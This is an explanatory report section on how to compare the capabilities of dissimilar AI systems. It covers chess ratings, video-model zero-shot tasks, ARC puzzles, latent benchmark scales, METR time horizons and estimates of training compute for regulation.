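An experiment at Google DeepMind shows how much the pool matters. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) built a chess player from a transformer, the type of network inside GPT-4. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish, the strongest chess program, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. This produced about 15 billion examples. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To play, it rates every legal move and picks the highest-rated, without the look-ahead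 search that Stockfish and AlphaZero use.

The network had a rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but 2299 against other programs. These ratings are not on the same scale, where a 596-point gap would mean that one player was expected to score 97% against the other. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost positions while programs play on, that programs punish the network's occasional blunders more severely, and that the two pools of players are hard to compare.

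They also ran a tournament among programs, with 400 games per pair, and set most of the players 10,000 chess puzzles. Some of their results:

| Player | Searches ahead? | Tournament Elo | Lichess Elo against programs | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | yes | 2935 | 2940 | 100% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | yes | 2470 | not tested | 95.6% |
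| Transformer, 270 million parameters | no | 2299 | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, position-judging network only | no | 1992 | not tested | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, move-proposing network only | no | 1777 | not tested | 56.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | no | not tested | 1755 | 66.5% |

Much of AlphaZero's strength comes from search, and it loses almost 700 points when it uses only its move-proposing network. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI language model from the generation before GPT-4, solved more of the puzzles than that network did. AlphaZero's position-judging network solved 82.0%, more than either. How AlphaZero compares with a language model therefore depends on which part of AlphaZero is tested.

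Ruoss and colleagues left GPT-4 out of the table because the researcher Nicholas Carlini had found that it struggled to finish a game without making an illegal move. GPT-4's rating would depend on how the evaluator treats illegal moves, even in a game with fixed rules and a clear winner. Counting an illegal move as a loss would give it a very low rating, and letting it try again would give it a higher one.

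Since 2025, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, have run Game Arena, a public chess contest for language models. According to the organisers, as quoted by Chessdom, the models play from text alone, with no tools and no move validation. OpenAI's o3 won the opening exhibition, a knockout among eight models in August 2025. The main ranking comes from a much larger all-play-all competition, for which Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* announced more than a hundred matches between each pair of models. In February 2026, Kelly reported in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the top Elo ratings, well ahead of the previous Gemini generation.

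These ratings rank language models only against each other, so they cannot show how any of them compares with AlphaZero. To make that comparison, a language model has to play an opponent from outside the pool. According to *ChessArena* (2026), none of 13 language models beat Maia-1100, a program that plays at the level of a human amateur, and some lost to a player that moves at random. Weakened versions of Stockfish can also serve as fixed opponents. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) puts Stockfish's lowest setting at about 1,320 Elo and its highest at 3,200 or more, but these values change with the hardware, the program version and the time allowed.

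*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings for two top chess programs from an April 2026 list for computer programs: 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, the open-source program that follows AlphaZero's design. According to the paper, no known language model had reached competition-level chess by reasoning in words. The best language models have improved since then, but they would still have to improve a great deal to reach these ratings.

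Superhuman chess does not need a regulator. Ruoss and colleagues note that machines have been better than humans at chess for decades, with limited effects on the world. Game Arena has added poker and Werewolf, a party game in which players talk to find the liars among them. The same language models can enter all three contests. AlphaZero could not play Werewolf, and it would also fail at poker because its search assumes a board that both players can see in full.

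### Visual tasks

The third comparison concerns Veo 3, a system that makes video clips and whose breadth is in doubt. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) suspected that it could do much more. "Zero-shot" means that a model attempts a task from an instruction alone, without training for that task. The researchers gave Veo 3 a starting image and a written instruction, and it produced an eight-second clip. To test maze solving, for example, they supplied a picture of a maze and told Veo 3 to slide a red circle along the path to a green one. A program then checked whether the circle had passed through a wall.

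For a first survey, Wiedemer and colleagues gave Veo 3 twelve attempts at each of 62 tasks and judged the clips themselves. It sharpened a blurred photograph every time and outlined the edges of objects in 92% of attempts. It completed a small Sudoku with four rows in 67% of attempts and got a mouse through a maze to its cheese in 17%. It popped numbered bubbles in the right order in only 8% of attempts, and completed a puzzle in the style of ARC-AGI at the same rate. They take any success rate above zero as a sign that the model has the ability, which is generous for a task with one success in twelve.

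They also measured seven tasks more carefully. On most of these they report the best of ten attempts, as in the following results:

| Task | Veo 3 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Finding edges (score from 0 to 1) | 0.77 | 0.90 for the best specialist model |
| Separating objects (score from 0 to 1) | 0.74 | 0.73 for Nano Banana, Google's image editor |
| Lining up the right number of animals | 93% | 69% for random guessing |
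| Solving small mazes | 78% | 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2 |

The 69% chance rate is the probability that a guesser choosing among nine possible counts is right at least once in ten tries. Best-of-ten scores therefore don't measure how often a user would get a correct answer on the first attempt. On some tasks, Veo 3 did worse than chance. When it had to complete a visual analogy by rotating or reflecting an object, it scored below the one-in-three chance rate, which suggests a systematic error.

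Even so, the study is evidence for PauseAI's conjecture that a strong video model might not stay narrow. Veo 3's developers had not explicitly trained it for any of these perceptual tasks except removing noise from images, just as OpenAI had not designed GPT-4 around the bar exam. Veo 3 is broader than AlphaFold or AlphaZero, but its breadth is nearly all visual, and specialist models still beat it on many of the tasks. None of the 62 tasks comes close to PauseAI's example of a film in which an AI plans a successful takeover.

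### The same task in another format

Wiedemer and colleagues also gave the mazes to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini did better than Veo 3 on small mazes drawn in text characters, but Veo 3 did better on larger mazes, nine cells by nine. Gemini generally struggled when it received the maze as a picture. Which model does better therefore depends on the size of the maze and on which model was given an unfamiliar format.

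Usually no task format suits every system equally well. People see an ARC puzzle as coloured squares, while ARC Prize gives it to language models as rows of numbers, where a vertical line no longer looks like a line. In the chess study, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct received the full list of moves, while the transformer saw only the current position. It therefore couldn't tell when a position was about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw, so its developers had to add a separate check.

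The output can also cause problems, because Veo 3 tends to keep a scene moving after it has finished the task and may spoil a correct answer before the clip ends. Wiedemer and colleagues found that it helped to give Veo 3 something else to animate, such as a spinning colour wheel in the corner. For several tasks, they report results for both the best frame of a clip, which overstates what a user could rely on, and the last frame, which may understate what Veo 3 can do.

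### Practice and effort

Almost all the systems that do well on ARC puzzles have been prepared for them, although the puzzles are supposed to make preparation impossible. Jolicoeur-Martineau recoloured, rotated, flipped and shifted the grids to make 1,000 altered copies of every training puzzle, then trained the network on them for about three days. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 in its first public test, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* notes that OpenAI had trained that version on 75% of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize did not know how much this had helped.

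Developers may also train on a test without meaning to. ARC Prize's prompt for testing Gemini 3 Deep Think mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but the model's written reasoning used ARC's colour code, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta. ARC Prize concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model's training, and that the public and private puzzles may now be too similar for keeping the private ones secret to protect the test.

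Equal practice is hard to define for such different systems. The Tiny Recursive Model was trained only on grids, though on many of them, while a language model is trained on a large part of the internet, which probably includes discussions of these puzzles. An evaluator could test every system as its developer released it, or could train each one on the test's subject first. The choice matters in chess too. *ChessArena* reports that Qwen3-8B, a small language model, came close to much larger reasoning models after extra chess training. The score after extra training may be more relevant to concerns about misuse, because a user who can download a model can train it further.

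Scores also depend on how the test is run. The Tiny Recursive Model normally solves 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle and chooses an answer by vote. When Roye-Azar and colleagues allowed it one pass per puzzle, its score dropped from 40% to 29.25%. When Veo 3 had to complete symmetrical patterns, its scores with the best and worst wordings of the instruction differed by 40 percentage points for recognisable shapes and 64 for random patterns.

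The company Poetiq wrote software that makes Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and revise its answers. Without changing the model itself, the software raised its score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. A capability cutoff between those scores would apply to Gemini 3 Pro only if it were tested with the software.

ARC Prize deals with this partly by reporting cost alongside score. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, for a newer version of the benchmark built around interactive environments, plots score against cost. ARC Prize also verifies an unusual system only if the full run costs less than $10,000 and finishes in under 12 hours. An equal dollar budget can at least be applied to every kind of system. Even a small model can be expensive to run if it needs a lot of computation for every puzzle. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, with 27 million parameters, cost $1.48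 per puzzle in its verification run on ARC-AGI-1, more than Gemini 3 Pro cost on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

Wiedemer and colleagues argue that their scores are a lower bound on what Veo 3 can do, since better instructions might raise them. In most capability tests, success without prior exposure to the answers shows that a system can do the task, but a system may also fail because the tester gave it poor instructions. This is a problem for a cutoff, because a developer who wants to stay below it has little reason to look for the best instructions.

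### When one system uses another

Game Arena has good reason to ban tools. A language model that could send each position to Stockfish would play like Stockfish, and a contest between two such models would mostly test whether they copied the moves correctly. Outside a contest, connecting the two is sensible, but the result is odd to compare with GPT-4. If GPT-4 passed its chess positions to Stockfish and did everything else itself, the combination would dominate GPT-4, because it would be far better at chess and no worse at anything else, even though nobody had trained a new model.

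Connecting two existing systems, such as a language model and a chess program, creates a new and more capable system but no new model, so the combination would count as new under a rule about systems but not under a rule about models. This hardly matters for chess, but a language model could also operate a program that designs proteins, and a user without the training to run that program might then be able to use it by asking in plain English.

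Several of the systems in these comparisons combined more than one model or program. When the DeepMind chess transformer is winning easily, it can switch between plans and fail to win, so Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish confirm that the position was winning and choose among the transformer's top moves. The entry that won the 2025 ARC Prize competition, with 24% on ARC-AGI-2, combined parts based on the Tiny Recursive Model with another model that its developers trained further during the test. Google's interface to Veo 3 includes a language model that rewrites the user's instruction before the video model receives it. Wiedemer and colleagues think the Sudoku solutions probably came from this language model.

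An evaluator can sometimes find out which part of a system is responsible for a result by testing the parts separately, as Ruoss and colleagues did with AlphaZero's networks. Wiedemer and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the starting images for the maze, symmetry and robot-navigation tasks, and it could not reliably solve them, which suggests that the video model itself solved them. This approach does not work for a robot-control model such as RT-2, because the language model itself produces the motor commands, so the evaluator has to test the system as a whole.

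## Placing different tests on one scale

A head-to-head comparison needs a task that both systems can attempt, and most pairs of unlike systems share no such task. Schools have a milder version of this problem when two pupils sit different exams. If enough other pupils sat both, an examiner can work out which exam was harder and adjust the marks. Researchers have used the same idea to place AI models tested on different benchmarks on a latent scale, a single ability score inferred from results on many benchmarks. Others have built scales from what tasks demand or how long people take to do them.

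### Item response models

The statistical method, called item response theory, comes from educational testing. It assigns each test-taker an ability and each item, or exam question, a difficulty. The chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between the two. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, explains that the common two-parameter version also gives each item a "discrimination", which measures how sharply the item separates test-takers near a given ability.

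This is close to the Elo formula for chess, with an exam question in place of the opponent. Epoch AI's *Capabilities index* makes the same comparison, noting that both chess players and chess puzzles have Elo ratings.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the method to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Epoch AI now publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its formula is

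score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(b) × (C(m) − D(b))))

where

- score(m, b) is the share of benchmark b that model m is expected to get right
- C(m) is the model's capability
- D(b) is the benchmark's difficulty, so a model whose capability equals it should score 50%
- α(b) is the benchmark's slope, which determines how fast scores rise around that point

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the current index. A model has to gain about 13 points on the index to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, but about 35 points to do the same on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models that score near 145.4 on the index, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

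Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible pairs of model and benchmark had no score. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They started with every capability and difficulty at zero and every slope at 1, then adjusted them all by computer to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. The fit used no information about a model's size, release date or training compute.

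Many sets of numbers fit the scores equally well. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, because capability and difficulty affect them only through the difference between the two. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves them unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore set the zero and the unit by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65.

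The current index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and uses a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch AI now sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI warns in its FAQ that a model's value is meaningful only in comparison with those of other models.

### Linking two groups of systems

A fit of this kind can compare two models that share no benchmark, but only if other models connect them through shared benchmarks. Suppose two language models, L1 and L2, take a written exam, while two chess programs, P1 and P2, solve chess puzzles. The scores below are invented. To keep the arithmetic simple, both tests have a slope of 1, and the exam has a difficulty of 0.

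| System | Written exam | Chess puzzles | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| L2 | 73% | not tested | 1 |
| P1 | not tested | 50% | d |
| P2 | not tested | 73% | d + 1 |

Here d is the difficulty of the puzzles, which the table does not determine. Both chess programs rank below both language models if d is −5 and above them if d is 5, and the formula reproduces all four scores either way. Testing a thousand more chess programs on the puzzles would not determine d either. In a real fit the slopes are also unknown, so we could not even tell whether P1 and P2 are further apart than L1 and L2.

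Suppose the language models now try the puzzles, and L1 solves 5% and L2 solves 12%. That puts them about 3 units and 2 units below the difficulty of the puzzles, so d is 3. P1's capability is then 3 and P2's is 4, which makes both chess programs "more capable" than both language models, even though neither program has answered an exam question and the two kinds of system have been compared only on chess puzzles.

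A link through the exam would give a very different answer. If someone attached a crude text interface to P2 and it then scored 5% on the exam, its capability would be about −3 judged by the exam and 4 judged by the puzzles. A fit that includes both links must compromise between these values and will predict some scores badly. The ranking therefore depends on which tests happen to connect the two groups, which is the dispute about weights again.

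The Tiny Recursive Model illustrates how far off a single link could be. If Epoch AI's difficulty and slope for ARC-AGI apply to the model's 40% score in an independent rerun, the formula gives an index value of about 143.5. That is closer to GPT-5's value than to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, even though the model can't read a sentence. Epoch AI avoids such results by including only models with at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, which the Tiny Recursive Model does not have.

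The index would also exclude AlphaZero, AlphaFold and GraphCast, because none of the paper's 38 benchmarks tests what they do. Their usual measures are also hard to include. The index needs scores between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI leaves out benchmarks that report Elo-style ratings.

Even language models are hard to place on one scale when few results link one set of tests to another. *Epoch AI*, a page of third-party notes on the institute, describes a version of the index that Anthropic built for internal use, with about 300 models and hundreds of mostly private benchmarks. Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's because few results connect the private data to the public data.

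### One main factor among language models

A single number can summarise many tests only if the tests rank systems in largely the same order, as they do for language models. Ho and colleagues checked how well their fitted capabilities reproduced the actual scores, using R², the share of the variation in scores that a prediction accounts for. R² averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. The scale is also fairly robust to the choice of tests. When they dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, the median estimate of progress at the frontier was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the full set, and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64.

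The exceptions follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability score predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a photograph was taken, several Gemini models beat their predictions and several Claude models fell short. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly the same data by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who found that two components explain most of the variation. The first is roughly general capability, and the second, which Burnham called "Claudiness", is a profile of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

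There is good evidence for one main factor among language models and some evidence for a smaller second one. This is probably because developers train similar networks on similar text, and more computation or better data tends to improve many skills at once. Ho and colleagues found that capability rises roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute.

There is no such reason for specialist models to share a factor, because making AlphaFold better at proteins does not make it better at chess. Suppose three models specialize in chess, proteins and weather, and each scores 90 on its own test and 0 on the other two. The correlation between any two of the tests is then −0.5, because a system that does well on one does badly on the other. If the evaluator leaves the tests a model cannot take blank instead of scoring them 0, there is no correlation to calculate. A program could still output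 a "general capability" score for each model, but the score would not correspond to any underlying ability.

Epoch AI acknowledges in its FAQ that highly specialised models may receive low scores despite being very capable in their domain. It also publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics. Someone could build a similar index for protein models if enough of them had results on the same tests. That index could show how ESM3 compares with other protein models, but not with GPT-4.

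### Scales built from task demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, object to latent scales even for language models, because the factors depend on which models and benchmarks are included. They point out that two studies a few months apart found different factors. They instead define the scales in advance and rate each question by what it demands. The work later appeared in *Nature* (AlphaGalileo, *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*).

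Of the 18 scales, eleven concern cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning or modelling other people's minds, five concern fields of knowledge, and two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. Each scale runs from 0, meaning no demand, to "5+". A classic psychology puzzle is to say where Sally will look for her marble after Anne has moved it without her knowing. The puzzle might rate 4 for modelling minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

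Zhou and colleagues wrote a rubric for each scale, with three sample questions per level, and used the language model GPT-4o to apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. They compared a sample of its ratings with levels that five people had agreed on, and the correlations ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 depending on the scale.

The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models. To measure a model's ability on one scale, they kept only the questions on which no other demand was higher than the one being measured, plotted the success rate at each level and fitted a curve. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, scored 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences and averaged 62% on those questions. Filling the test with copies of the hardest questions would push the average below 40%, but the ability would still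 be 4.3. Adding another model to the study would not change the ability either.

The ratings also help predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. A model with level 2 of an ability will probably fail a question that demands level 4. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple predictor on the 18 demands plus a rating of how hard the answer is to guess, and compared it with a language model they had trained to predict success from the question's wording. The scores below show how often a predictor gives a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

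| Test questions come from | Demand ratings | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|
| the same tasks as the training data | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The demand ratings have their advantage on unfamiliar material, where a regulator would most want it. The drop to 0.75 is still considerable, and Zhou and colleagues attribute it mainly to some kinds of question being missing from their set.

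Scales of this sort seem promising for comparing unlike systems because the systems do not have to share a test. The *ADELE technical blog* suggests that the underlying capabilities may appear in "humans, animals and machines". But the first version of the rubrics covers only text, and Zhou and colleagues list robotics and multimodal systems among its omissions.

GPT-4o could probably still rate a written description of a protein task. Predicting a structure from a sequence of amino acids would presumably get the top level for knowledge of the natural sciences and for spatial reasoning. But AlphaFold succeeds at this task and can't answer a level 1 question about what plants need to grow. The method relies on success falling as demands rise, and for AlphaFold the reverse happens, so there is no sensible level to report as its ability.

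Weather is much harder to forecast on some days than on others, but the written task is the same every day and would get the same ratings, so the scales could not predict when GraphCast will go wrong. Somebody would have to write new scales, about storms or the length of the forecast, and those would not apply to chess or bar exams.

### Human percentiles and time horizons

A score can also compare a system with people, as GPT-4's bar exam percentile and the rows of the "Levels of AGI" grid do. Percentiles express results from different tasks in the same form, but they depend on who is in the comparison group. On a bar exam, the 90th percentile of law graduates is a higher standard than the 90th percentile of the general population. The scale also ends at the best human, so it can't distinguish between two chess programs that both beat everyone.

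*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a LessWrong post, adds several tiers of human performance to Epoch AI's index. The post calls a single axis for people and AI models "arguably quite objectionable", since some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models. It then tests a version with four abilities.

METR, a research organisation that tests what advanced AI models can do, uses human time instead. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon comes from an item response model in which difficulty is the logarithm of human time. Leaving aside lucky guesses, the chance of success is

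p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

where h is the model's horizon, t is the time the task takes a person, and β is the slope. METR found an average slope of about 0.6 on its own tasks. At that slope, a model succeeds on 50% of tasks as long as its horizon, 14% of tasks eight times as long and 86% of tasks one-eighth as long.

METR's original study covered software and research tasks that take people between one second and 16 hours. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores predict METR's time horizons well, with an R² of 0.85. Their conversion formula gives GPT-4 a horizon of just under four minutes and GPT-5 one of about three hours.

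The obvious question is whether the measure works outside software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied it to nine existing benchmarks, with these results as of mid-2025:

| Domain | Horizon of the best models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, science questions and contest mathematics | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
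| Driving (Tesla) | estimated by a different method | about 20 months |
| Questions about videos | no meaningful horizon | none |

These are rough estimates. Many benchmarks record no human times, so METR had to get them elsewhere. For one mathematics benchmark, the researcher Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 problems and got 24 right. Where METR had only an overall score, it assumed a slope of 0.6 and calculated the time horizon that would produce that score.

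Tesla's self-driving software is the study's closest example of a system that is not a language model. METR used data submitted by users to find the average distance the software covers before a driver has to take over. METR converted distance into time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways, and counted an hour without a takeover as success at an hour-long task. If failures are equally likely at every moment, the 50% horizon is the average time between them multiplied by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. Software that needs help once an hour on average therefore has a horizon of about 42 minutes.

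This is a reasonable measure of reliability, but it doesn't measure quite the same thing as it does in programming. A two-hour drive is harder than a one-hour drive because there is more time for something to go wrong, whereas a two-hour programming problem may require an idea that a one-hour problem does not. METR also notes that people may use the software only in conditions they know it can handle, and that Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla but does not publish the necessary data. The method could extend to robot-control models such as RT-2. For a robotics benchmark, METR used the length of the demonstrations as the human time.

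The measure can fail, as it does on the video benchmarks. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, but the figure means very little because a longer video does not add many steps to answering a question. METR treats a horizon as meaningless if the slope is below 0.25 for more than half of the models. Price was no better as a measure of difficulty. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the pay for a job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

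Even for one model, horizons vary widely between tasks. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* notes that AI systems can quickly find information in texts that would take people days to read, while the best systems at the time completed just over 40% of simple computer tasks that take a person about two minutes. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude, and cautions that an eight-hour horizon is closer to a day's work by a new hire than by someone who knows the job.

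### A time horizon for AlphaFold

Specialist models may have very long time horizons. In a footnote, METR cites the researcher Tamay Besiroglu's observation that chess engines plausibly have time horizons of years. AlphaFold would do about as well. Determining one protein's structure in the laboratory, for instance by X-ray crystallography, can take months. If AlphaFold gets an adequate answer for at least half of the proteins that would take a laboratory six months, its horizon is at least six months, which is more than 10,000 times GPT-4's, counting 40-hour weeks.

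One AlphaFold prediction can save a great deal of skilled work if the user will accept a predicted structure instead of a measured one. The number therefore has some bearing on how much AlphaFold matters to biology, and so on its consequences.

A six-month time horizon would not mean that AlphaFold can carry out a six-month project. A language model usually has to get many steps right in a row to complete a long programming task, and METR suggests that this may be why long tasks are harder. AlphaFold runs one fairly short calculation, whatever the laboratory work would have involved. There is also little reason to expect its errors to increase with laboratory time. A protein can take years in the laboratory because it is hard to crystallize, while AlphaFold tends to do worse when a protein has few known relatives to learn from. The slope relating AlphaFold's errors to laboratory time might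 well be too low to pass METR's test, as it was for video.

The human time is also ambiguous. Six months is the time a laboratory takes to measure a structure, which is a different task from predicting it. A biologist who had to predict the structure from the sequence with pencil and paper would fail. A biologist with ordinary modern tools would run AlphaFold and finish the same day. The horizon is therefore six months, undefined or a few hours, depending on which of these cases sets the standard.

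Finally, a long horizon in one domain is not evidence of a long horizon in another. AlphaFold, for example, can't begin even the shortest of METR's software tasks. Ordinary programs are uneven in the same way. A spreadsheet can add a million numbers, which would take a person more than 500 hours at two seconds per number. A rule that applied to any system with a horizon above eight hours in any domain would therefore cover the spreadsheet but not GPT-4.

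## Training compute as a common unit

All the scales described so far start from test results, and GraphCast and GPT-4 have no test in common. But both are neural networks, and training each one took a certain number of arithmetic operations. These operations can be counted in the same way whether a network is learning chess, proteins or English, so training compute is the one measure that applies to nearly every AI model. It can usually be estimated, at least roughly, but it is much harder to say what it means for a weather model and a language model to have used the same amount.

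### Two ways to count

The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tells developers how to estimate training compute for the EU's AI Act, and it describes two methods. One starts from the design of the model. For a standard transformer that learns from text, the formula is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one, and text that the model goes through twice counts twice.

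Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models, explains where the 6 comes from. To process a token, the network does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 operations. To learn from the token, the computer then works backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or another 4. In one of the Commission's examples, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters is trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, so its training compute is 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5×10^22 FLOP.

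The formula needs adjusting for other designs. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so Epoch AI counts only those. For networks that are not transformers, Epoch AI adds up the operations layer by layer.

The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

where

- N is the number of chips
- L is how long they ran, in seconds
- H is the peak speed of one chip, in FLOP per second
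- U is the utilisation, the share of the peak speed that the chips achieved on average

The Commission estimates compute from hardware use for an image generator with a billion parameters, which took 200,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia's A100. At a peak of 300 trillion FLOP per second and a utilisation of 50%, this is about 10^23 FLOP. Utilisation is the weak point of the estimate because developers rarely publish it. Epoch AI puts it at 30% to 50% for typical large training runs, so a wrong guess within that range can change the result by up to two-thirds. The Commission lets developers use any method they believe is accurate within 30%.

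The hardware method works for any kind of network. The Tiny Recursive Model, for instance, took about three days to train on ARC puzzles. One of Nvidia's faster H100 chips performs about 1.3×10^20 FLOP in three days at 50% utilisation, so matching GPT-4's training compute in that time would have taken about 160,000 of these chips.

### What to count outside language

Developers of language models mostly start with text that already exists. AlphaZero had to produce its own training data by playing against itself, and it is unclear whether the compute used to play those games counts as training compute. For general-purpose models, the Commission's answer depends on the purpose of the count. In most cases, developers count only the operations that directly contribute to changing the parameters. To determine whether a model falls under the Act's stricter rules for "systemic risk", they count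 all the compute that contributed to its capabilities, including compute used to generate private training data, even data that they later threw away.

For self-play, the difference between the narrow and broad counts can be large. Suppose a chess network evaluates 64 possible continuations before each move and later learns from each position once. If one evaluation takes 1 unit of compute, choosing a move takes 64 units and learning from a position takes about 3. The narrow count, which includes only the learning, is then about 3 units per position. The broad count, which also includes choosing the moves, is about 67, or roughly 22 times as much for the same system.

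The Commission also lets developers leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, since such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. Read literally, this would let a developer who published all its self-play games leave out the compute used to play them.

Simulation causes similar problems, because a robot-control model may practise in a physics simulator whose operations are not those of a neural network. The Commission's general rule, to count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, would seem to include these operations, but its specific rule on synthetic data mentions only passes through a network. GraphCast learned from a historical weather record that a conventional forecasting model had helped to reconstruct, and nobody would normally count the compute used for that reconstruction as part of GraphCast's training. The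 DeepMind chess transformer is a more extreme case. It learned by imitating Stockfish's evaluations, so much of the computation behind its skill took place inside Stockfish.

When a developer starts from an existing model, both the Commission and Epoch AI include the base model's training compute in the total. A robot-control model built on GPT-4 would start at about 2×10^25 FLOP before any training on robot data. This is reasonable if the finished model can still do most of what GPT-4 can. If it lost language skills while learning to control a robot, the total would still include the compute used to acquire them.

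In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) would count only pre-training, the large initial run, and ignore later fine-tuning on more specific data. They argue that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total, and at most about 14% in the cases they know of. They mention one exception, a small robotics model called Swift, whose fine-tuning took about twice as much compute as its pre-training. Their rule is also hard to apply to AlphaZero, which learned from self-play from the start and had no separate pre-training phase.

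Computers can store numbers with fewer digits, which makes operations faster but less exact. The Commission and Epoch AI both count every operation equally, whatever its precision. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, objects that a model trained with less precise arithmetic usually performs worse than expected from its operation count. She adds that a rule about floating-point operations may not cover a model trained with whole numbers.

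### Estimates for the example systems

Public estimates of training compute for GPT-4 and the other systems in this comparison range from fairly detailed calculations to bare guesses that a model is above or below some level. The table also includes several other models for scale.

| System | Training compute in FLOP | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1×10^25 | Epoch AI, from second-hand reports about the hardware and training time |
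| Veo 3 (2025) | over 10^25, no figure | Epoch AI, from the quality of video models and Google's resources |
| Movie Gen (Meta, video, 2024) | just under 10^25 | reported figure, cited by Epoch AI |
| AlphaFold (2020), ESM3 (2024) | apparently below 10^25 | Epoch AI found no biological model above this level |
| AlphaZero (2017) | apparently below 10^25 | Epoch AI found no game-playing model above this level |
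| xTrimoPGLM (proteins, 2024) | about 6×10^23 | cited by Hooker |
| Stable Diffusion 3 (images, 2024) | under 10^23 | reported figure, cited by Epoch AI |
| Tiny Recursive Model (2025) | about 10^20 per chip | calculated above, assuming H100 chips |

In mid-2025, Epoch AI searched for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and found 33. Three, including Veo 3, were video generators, and nearly all the rest were language models. The largest with a compute figure was xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6×10^26 FLOP, about 22 times the estimate for GPT-4. The search covered only publicly disclosed models, so it could not rule out a secret specialist model above 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler estimate that specialised biological tools such as AlphaFold use roughly a hundredth of the training compute of general-purpose models.

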